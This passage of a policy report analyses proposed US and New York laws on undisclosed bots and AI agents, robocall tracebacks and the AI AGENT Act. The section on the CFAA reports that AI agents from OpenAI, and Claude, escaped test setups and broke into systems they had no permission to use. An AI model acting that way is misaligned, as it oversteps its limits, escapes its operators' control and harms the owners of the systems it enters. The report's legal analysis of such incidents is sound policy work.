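The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sponsors from both parties. It was still with a House committee on September 30, when executives from more than 300 news publishers were in Washington to lobby for it (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*). Reddit also supports it (Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*).

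New York's legislature passed its crawler bill on June 5. As of the last confirmed report, on October 13, the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026, *Web Scraping Digest*). In November, Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI systems warn users about mistakes. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she thought it might violate free-speech protections. Opponents of the crawler bill also raise free expression, but that bill covers far fewer situations, so the veto is little indication of its chances.

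Publishers complain that they pay for the servers that handle bot traffic, which is more than half of all traffic at some news sites, according to the newspaper company CNHI. They also complain that AI companies "free ride" on journalists' work and draw readers away, as the New York bill's sponsor argues in Bloomberg Government's report *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026). Disclosure helps with both problems only indirectly, by letting a publisher recognise the bot and then block it, charge for access or sue its owner.

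### Whom would the bills catch?

| Visitor | Federal bill | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's crawler posing as Chrome on a newspaper's site | Yes | Yes, if it burdens the newspaper or costs it money |
| The same crawler on a shop's site | Yes | No |
| A crawler that states its name and purpose but overloads the site | No | No |
| A named crawler that ignores robots.txt | No | No |
| Perplexity's Assistant, shopping on Amazon without its own user-agent string | Possibly | No |
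| An anonymous agent testing stolen cards at a shop | Yes, if anyone can find its operator | No |

The federal bill could give the FTC a case against Perplexity where Amazon's hacking claim has so far failed. The bill's ban on posing as a human does not require harm to the website. Perplexity could argue that leaving out a label is not the same as intentionally posing as a person, and the bill does not settle that question.

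The bills cover criminals but give them little reason to obey. Someone testing stolen cards already risks prison for fraud, so a further $53,000 penalty would add almost no deterrent. The bills are much more likely to affect companies that can be identified and located, and the CAN-SPAM Act also worked best against such companies.

Both bills define their targets broadly. The federal definition of "bot" includes any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website, terms that ordinarily cover web browsers. Chrome sends its name but not the reason for the user's visit, so a literal reading would make it a stealth bot. The user would break the law only if the visit was likely to burden the site, but the bill includes burdens on a site's "commercial operation", and a website might argue that an ad blocker imposes one. A court would probably reject that reading, though Congress could avoid the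 problem by excluding software that a person operates by hand.

It is also unclear what counts as one violation. If an undisclosed crawler makes 1,000 requests, the maximum federal penalty could be $53,000 if the whole visit is one violation, or $53 million if each request is. The FTC could not settle this with a regulation, because the bill gives it no power to issue any. Yet the bill lets states sue over violations of "a regulation promulgated under" it, which looks like a drafting mistake. Martinez and colleagues see a similar uncertainty in New York's daily penalty. At $15,000 a day, a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $450,000, but the state's bill leaves unclear whether crawling 20 newspapers would be one violation or 20.

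The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) would also let publishers use one of the state's powers. A publisher could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring a service provider to identify an alleged violator, without filing a lawsuit. The bill directs the clerk to issue the subpoena and does not require the publisher to show harm first. This could help publishers trace crawlers much faster than an agency would, though a residential proxy would still lead them to the wrong household. Martinez and colleagues add that nothing appears to limit how a publisher uses the name.

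### Objections from open-web advocates

EFF and other civil society groups asked Hochul to veto the New York bill, arguing that people sometimes have good reasons to crawl anonymously. EFF describes how The Markup, a nonprofit news site, used crawlers that looked like ordinary Firefox browsers and found that Amazon favoured its own brands over competitors with higher ratings. If the crawlers had announced themselves, Amazon could have shown them different results.

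That is a good argument against the federal bill but a weaker one against New York's, which protects news sites and not Amazon. EFF's Privacy Badger, which finds hidden trackers, is a better example because news sites can contain trackers too. EFF also says the bill would criminalise automated access, but the bill's penalties are only civil.

EFF makes a stronger point when it says that unmasking crawlers does not reduce the strain on servers. A million requests use the same capacity whether or not the crawler gives its name. Lawmakers worried about overload could limit how fast any bot may send requests, which would not affect a slow, anonymous research crawler.

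EFF's Tori Noble warns, in an article that Techdirt republished, that requiring bots to identify themselves makes it easier for websites to exclude competitors, critics and anyone who won't pay. Both bills leave websites free to do this because they adopt the duty that Pattison and colleagues propose for agents but not the matching limits they propose for platforms.

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, objects that New York's bill has no knowledge requirement, so a company could face penalties for a crawler that reached a news site by accident. It also objects that the bill does not say who is responsible when an agent acts for a customer. If a user tells an agent to summarise a newspaper article, either the user or the developer could be the "operator" who deployed it. The bill should specify the developer, since it controls what the agent discloses.

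NetChoice says disclosing everything that content "could be used for" is unworkable. A search company may not know today what it will build from its index next year. Publishers would get most of the same information if operators had to state their current purpose and update that statement when it changes.

### Is it a crime if nobody told the agent to break in?

Someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's records violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), just as they would with any other hacking tool. Prosecutors have a much harder time convicting someone whose agent was given a lawful goal and broke in on its own, because the CFAA requires intentional access.

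This question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic found similar intrusions by Claude. On August 5, Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt a general view that the companies probably had not violated the CFAA, partly because no person had decided to break in.

OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the question that divided Amazon and Perplexity does not arise. The agents also entered systems they had no permission to use. Intent seems to be missing, because a person who thinks they are attacking their own test system doesn't intend to enter someone else's. OpenAI meant its agents to attack a test environment, and Anthropic's staff believed that their models had no internet access.

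Some people compare these incidents to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled many computers. Its creator, Robert Morris, had not meant to do so much damage, but a jury convicted him under the CFAA. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. Morris designed the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of a test that OpenAI thought was sealed.

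The CFAA covers some damage that a person causes recklessly or unintentionally, but only if the person intended the unauthorised access, so those offences don't solve the problem. Britain's basic hacking offence similarly requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised.

A prosecutor would have a better case if an operator learned that an agent had broken into a company and then ran the agent again unchanged. A jury might conclude that the operator now wanted the break-ins. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert in June, but from the published account, this looks more like poor judgement than a plan to attack anyone.

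The intent requirement protects ordinary users, who should not go to prison because an agent did something they never imagined. It may also encourage people to keep their instructions vague. Someone who wants a competitor's customer list could give an agent hacking tools, ask for "everything you can find", and avoid asking how it got the answer. Juries can infer intent from such behaviour, but investigators would first need the instructions and logs.

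Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Masnick quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be more eager to charge a Chinese AI company than an American one, and that an attack on critical infrastructure would be easier to prosecute than the copying of data. If nationality did affect who was charged, the law would deter foreign developers but leave American ones to police themselves.

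Agencies can still act when they can't prove a crime. The FTC can act against an unfair business practice without showing that the company intended harm, and the federal bill's ban on burdensome stealth bots would not require intent either. A developer that carelessly released an agent could therefore owe a penalty or damages even if nobody at the company had committed a crime.

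## How could the work be divided between companies and the state?

Companies can see abuse as it happens, while agencies have powers that companies lack, so many schemes divide the work between them. US phone companies and regulators have done this most thoroughly, to fight robocalls. For AI agents, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would have the FTC register agents and require large platforms to admit them. Some AI researchers instead want private registries that reveal who is behind an agent only after a legal process.

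| Scheme | Who sets the rules | Who detects abuse | Who punishes | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bots (BOTS Act) | Congress; ticket sellers set the limits | Ticket sellers | The FTC and the states | Courts |
| Robocalls | Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Phone companies and an industry group | Phone companies cut off callers; the FCC cuts off phone companies | Phone companies, for blocked calls; the FCC and courts, for FCC orders |
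| AI AGENT Act (proposed) | Congress and the FTC; platforms set security standards | Platforms and certifiers | Platforms deny access; the FTC fines and deregisters | The FTC |
| Private agent registries (proposed) | Industry | Whoever deals with the agent | Courts, under existing law | Nobody in particular |

The EU's trusted flaggers are another mixture, in which regulators approve the experts who report illegal content and platforms decide what to remove.

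### Signing phone calls

The TRACED Act of 2019 led the FCC to require phone companies to sign calls using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings. "Full" means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. "Partial" means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and "gateway" means it has verified neither. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the rating to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

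As with Web Bot Auth, a valid signature doesn't show that the caller is honest, so the FCC also makes phone companies describe their efforts against illegal calls in a public database. If the FCC removes a company from the database, every other phone company must refuse its calls, which effectively shuts it down.

### One traceback, step by step

A call often passes through several phone companies, each of which knows only which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, follows the call back along this chain. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes the process. Suppose a scammer leaves a voicemail pretending to be from a bank:

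1. The recipient flags the message in a call-blocking app such as YouMail, which sends the recording and call details to the group. Police, phone companies and the bank itself can also ask for a traceback, though the bank may have to pay.
2. The group's staff check that the source is credible, that the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and that the case is worth their time.
3. The group notifies the recipient's phone company through a secure website. That company looks up who handed it the call and enters the name.
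4. The next company does the same, and so on up the chain. Each must answer within 24 hours.
5. The chain ends at the company whose customer made the call, or at a dead end. If the company finds that its customer broke the law, it must stop the calls, for instance by closing the account.
6. The group can refer the case to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general.

The average traceback in 2024 had 4.9 steps between companies, so it would take about five days if each company used its full 24 hours. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every company in the chain. The spam prosecutor in Washington State, who had no comparable system, spent four months on one sender and made 14 formal demands.

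### What tracebacks have achieved

In 2024, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls and 1,408 live scam calls, each a sample from a larger campaign. In 69 percent of completed tracebacks, the caller's phone company warned the caller or closed the account, down from 84 percent in 2023. The group does not report how many callers kept calling after a warning.

The most dramatic success was against a campaign selling car warranties, which made more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021. Rupy (2026) told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* that these calls fell by 80 percent within 24 hours after the FCC directed US phone companies to act against them. Rupy helped develop the traceback group and is not a neutral witness, but the timing is good evidence that the order worked. The FCC also fined the companies behind the campaign and, when they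 didn't pay, referred the debt to the Justice Department in 2023.

Agencies have collected very little from robocallers. The FCC referred nine unpaid fines to the Justice Department between 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho resident in 2024, while the FCC says that neither agency collected anything that year. Both could be right if a court awarded the money but the man had not yet paid.

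The FCC has had more effect by removing phone companies from its database. In August 2025 it removed 185 that had appeared in tracebacks, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Individual cases can be slower. Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes a company that the FCC warned in September 2025 but did not order removed until March 2026, even though the company had kept transmitting suspected illegal calls after the warning.

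The number of robocalls has barely changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports about 50 to 55 billion a year for the past five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports 48.7 billion for the 12 months to July 2026. These totals include school closure notices and appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 percent of robocalls in July 2026.

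Scam calls seem to have become less common. Bercu (2025), the traceback group's director, told Congress that they had fallen by about half since March 2021 and that complaints to the FCC had fallen by more than 77 percent since 2018. The complaint figure looks too high. The FCC received just over 230,000 complaints in 2018 and about 73,000 in 2024 under its do-not-call rules alone. Complaints had therefore fallen by at most 68 percent by 2024, and reaching 77 percent would have taken another steep fall in 2025.

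### Why unwanted calls persist

Starting a small internet phone company is cheap, so a scammer who loses one can find or create another. In 2024, the Industry Traceback Group's tracebacks identified 275 phone companies it had never seen before. *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, by the anti-robocall software vendor TransNexus, reports at least 30 new ones a month that year. Some had registered in the FCC's database under stolen identities.

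Only about 45 percent of calls carry a full signature, partly because many small companies still use old equipment that can't handle one. Signatures can also be misleading. About 75 tracebacks in 2025 found a false number with the highest rating, and in about 45 the scammer had hacked a legitimate calling system.

Other callers avoid the system. Some use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and make calls appear to come from ordinary mobile phones. Others send texts, which phone companies do not yet sign. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

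It is unclear how many illegal callers are abroad. Fewer than 10 percent of tracebacks ended in a foreign country in 2025, down from about half in 2020. But the group relies on phone companies to report their own locations, and an overseas scammer can open an account with an American company. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a significant share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, still come from abroad.

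Regulators and lawmakers are trying to close some of these gaps. Rupy says that the FCC is considering vetting phone companies before it admits them to the database, and a House bill would make them post a bond before doing business. The FCC (2026) also plans a public scorecard of how well phone companies protect their customers.

### Tracing agents instead of calls

A shop attacked by an agent could start a similar traceback through its CDN, the proxy service, the cloud host and the model provider. A deadline for these companies to respond would help most with residential proxies, because an investigator who traces a request to a household usually has to stop there, even though the proxy service may know which customer sent the traffic through that home.

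The enforcement would be harder to copy. Phone companies know which company hands them each call, so they can refuse calls from one the FCC has removed from its list. A website's operator doesn't know which proxy service a visit came through, if any, and no US agency keeps a list of companies that may send web traffic. Blocking the internet provider would cut off its innocent customers. Proxy companies can also resell each other's capacity, as IPIDEA did, so new ones could appear as quickly as new phone companies do.

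### The AI AGENT Act

Tracebacks don't help legitimate agents that platforms turn away. Senator Mark Warner's bill tries to protect those agents while giving platforms a way to exclude dangerous ones. Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on July 21 as its only listed sponsor (U.S. Senate, 2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as still pending there. The details below come from the U.S. Senate discussion draft that Warner released in June, which has the same main parts.

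The draft covers consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, such as the largest shops, banks and social networks. Their users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them "on the same terms as a user". Each service would have to offer these agents an interface on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it connected its own agent, it would have to give competing agents equivalent access.

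Platforms could still limit how often agents make requests and charge reasonable fees for requests above the limit. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. An agent's provider could ask the FTC to review a fee or limit it thought unreasonable.

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used these interfaces. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they meet the law's requirements. The FTC or a certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft does not say whether a provider could use the interfaces before that evaluation. If so, a dishonest provider might have six months of access before anyone checked its declaration.

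If a platform thought an agent was unsafe, it could deny access immediately. It would then have to explain the decision to the provider and the FTC, which would publish the explanation without personal or sensitive business information. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The agency could restore access if the denial was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it. Under these rules, Amazon could still have blocked Muse within seconds, but it would have had to give reasons that the FTC could review.

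Agents would also owe duties to their users, which no contract could waive. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or use the user's data for advertising. It would have to follow the user's directions and keep records of what it did. These duties protect the user more than the websites the agent visits. For example, the user could tell the agent to delete its records, so a fraudster could erase evidence.

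Independent certifiers could check that agents met these duties, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone showed otherwise. The FTC could not recognise a certifier if a single agent provider or platform owned it, controlled it or provided most of its revenue. But a certifier funded equally by three providers would still qualify, even though it would have a financial reason to avoid upsetting any of them.

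The FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of about $53,000 per violation. A platform that unlawfully shut out 1,000 users' agents could therefore face a penalty of up to about $53 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, as Perplexity's Comet does. The bill also does not specify who pays when an agent misunderstands "book a good hotel in New York" and chooses one the user cannot afford. Most small shops and news sites fall below the bill's size threshold, so they could continue to block any agents they chose.

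### Can anyone audit the agents, and should the FTC decide?

The law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology for checking these duties exists yet. An investigator would need a reliable record of what an agent did and why, but developers cannot yet reliably explain an agent's reasoning. For example, an agent that recommends an expensive camera might be serving its developer, or might have wrongly inferred that the user cares more about quality than price. When several agents work together, it may also be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result.

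This is a serious objection to the duty of loyalty but a weaker one to using the bill against abuse, because a log can show that an agent tried 40 card numbers at a checkout even if it doesn't show why. Goodman also thinks a capable regulator could push companies to develop better auditing.

Goodman is less confident that the FTC is the right regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to politics. A registry would let the agency decide which companies may offer agents on the largest platforms. An administration could use that power to favour an ally or punish a critic, even if the bill requires the FTC to give other reasons.

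The FTC may also have too few staff. It would have to assess registrations, recognise certifiers and hear disputes over fees and denials, but it plans to employ only about 1,100 people for all its work. The draft adds to the workload by counting anyone who runs an agent for themselves as a provider, so a student using OpenClaw on Amazon through the new interface would have to register with the FTC. An exemption for personal use would reduce the work for both the student and the FTC. Fraudsters would then claim to be hobbyists, however, so platforms would need strict limits on unregistered agents.

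### Registries without a new agency

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a system that would not need a new law or agency. A person or company would register an agent with a private registry and receive an identifier. A shop could confirm that someone is responsible for the agent without learning who, as with the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues suggested. If the agent caused harm, the registry or a neutral third party holding the data would reveal the name after a legal process.

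Websites could ask agents for more information when the risk is higher. An agent reading a news article might not have to provide any, while one moving a large sum of money might have to show who authorised it. This would protect anonymity better than New York's crawler bill, under which a publisher could get a name from a court clerk without first showing harm.

Criminals would have little reason to register, so the system would mainly help websites recognise legitimate agents. If registration became necessary in practice, a registry could shut people out of much of the web by refusing them, and Hadfield and colleagues do not propose anyone to hear their complaints.

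Alan Chan, who also led the work on agent IDs, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of the systems agents need. He reasons that people won't buy agents they can't control and that websites want to admit useful agents while keeping out harmful ones. Companies therefore have good reasons to build spending limits, identification systems and bot filters on their own.

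Governments would fill particular gaps. Only they can let an agent's software confirm that its owner's government ID is genuine. They may also be needed for risks that no single customer considers when choosing an agent. Suppose many businesses use the same agent to manage inventory, and an attacker hijacks every copy with one malicious web page. A shared monitoring system could detect the pattern, and a "circuit breaker" could pause the agents, as stock exchanges pause trading during a crash. Chan notes that US regulators standardised trading pauses only after the crash of 1987.

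Otherwise, Chan wants governments mostly to watch for security failures, favouritism and incompatible systems, and to intervene if they find evidence of them. The spread of signed requests supports Chan's prediction that companies would build identification systems themselves. But the blocks of autumn 2026 are some evidence of favouritism, because Amazon blocked Muse while offering its own shopping assistant, and several shops admitted Muse because they were Meta's partners. Some of those decisions may have had good security reasons, so an agency with access to the platforms' records would be useful.

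### Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

An agency can act only on incidents it knows about. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) says the Secure AI Development Act, announced on the same day as the AI AGENT Act, would create a voluntary, aviation-style system for reporting AI safety incidents, require secure testing of the most advanced models before release, and improve information sharing between developers and government.

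In the US aviation system, pilots and others report mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator and removes their names from the reports. Someone who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. This gives people a reason to admit errors that nobody else noticed, such as the intrusions that Anthropic found only by searching its own records.

Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. A voluntary system would also miss incidents at companies that never check their logs. California made some reports compulsory from January 2026, but only for developers of very large models and for a narrow set of severe incidents, which might not include a break-in that injured nobody.

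Companies also need to warn each other quickly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server controlling it, with other companies and the government. Before sharing, they must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. If they follow the law's rules, it protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, including most antitrust claims.

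The Act would cover warnings about an agent that breaks into websites, but its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. A group of shops could therefore share information about an intruder's methods under the Act, but could not use it to protect an agreement to exclude a price-comparison agent.

The law expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. It protects companies that share information after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. These repeated short extensions make it risky to build a permanent warning system around the law.

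### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A model provider can scan its customers' instructions for signs of fraud without a warrant, although privacy law and the provider's own promises may limit this scanning. If the provider gives police what it found, they can generally examine the same material but cannot search further. The Supreme Court set that rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after delivery workers opened a damaged package and found drugs.

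A company's search can become a government search if officials are too closely involved. The Ninth Circuit considers whether officials knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help them or had its own reasons. If the FBI asked a model provider to monitor a suspect's agent, the provider would probably be searching on the FBI's behalf, and the FBI would need a warrant. If the provider was already monitoring everyone to protect its service, the search would probably still count as private.

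A legal duty to search can also turn a private search into a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railroads' drug tests as government searches because federal rules required some and strongly encouraged others, although it upheld the tests. US law on child sexual abuse images largely avoids this problem by requiring online services to report images they find, without requiring them to look. Congress could do the same for AI agents by requiring providers to report serious attacks but letting providers decide how to detect them.

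Automated detection can also limit what police may search without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to view the attachments, though some other courts have disagreed. If a provider's software flags thousands of agents and its staff read only a few of the agents' instructions, investigators in the Ninth Circuit might need a warrant to read the rest.

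These limits mainly affect punishment, because a judge can exclude illegally obtained evidence from a criminal trial. They do not prevent a provider from closing the account. They also hinder tracebacks less, because tracebacks mostly use records of who passed on a call, and the Constitution protects such records less than the contents of private messages.

### When a request to block becomes a threat

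Officials sometimes want companies to block things that the government could not lawfully ban. The First Amendment allows officials to persuade a company to suppress speech, but not to coerce it into doing so.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional if true. In such cases, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

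An FTC official could therefore tell Cloudflare that a proxy network was testing stolen cards on shops' sites and ask it to respond. Testing stolen cards is not protected speech, so blocking it would suppress nobody's views. But if the official hinted that the FTC would investigate Cloudflare unless it blocked a journalist's crawler, the request would look much more like Vullo's alleged offer.

The target of a platform's action may struggle to prove that the government caused it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the legal right to bring a claim) to seek a preliminary injunction, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons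 to remove such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had probably caused the removals or would cause more.

A journalist whose crawler stopped working would have the same problem, since Cloudflare blocks many crawlers for its own reasons and the journalist might never learn that an official had asked for the block. Formal orders are easier to challenge. When the FCC tells phone companies to stop carrying a company's calls, it publishes an order that names the company and states which rules the company broke.
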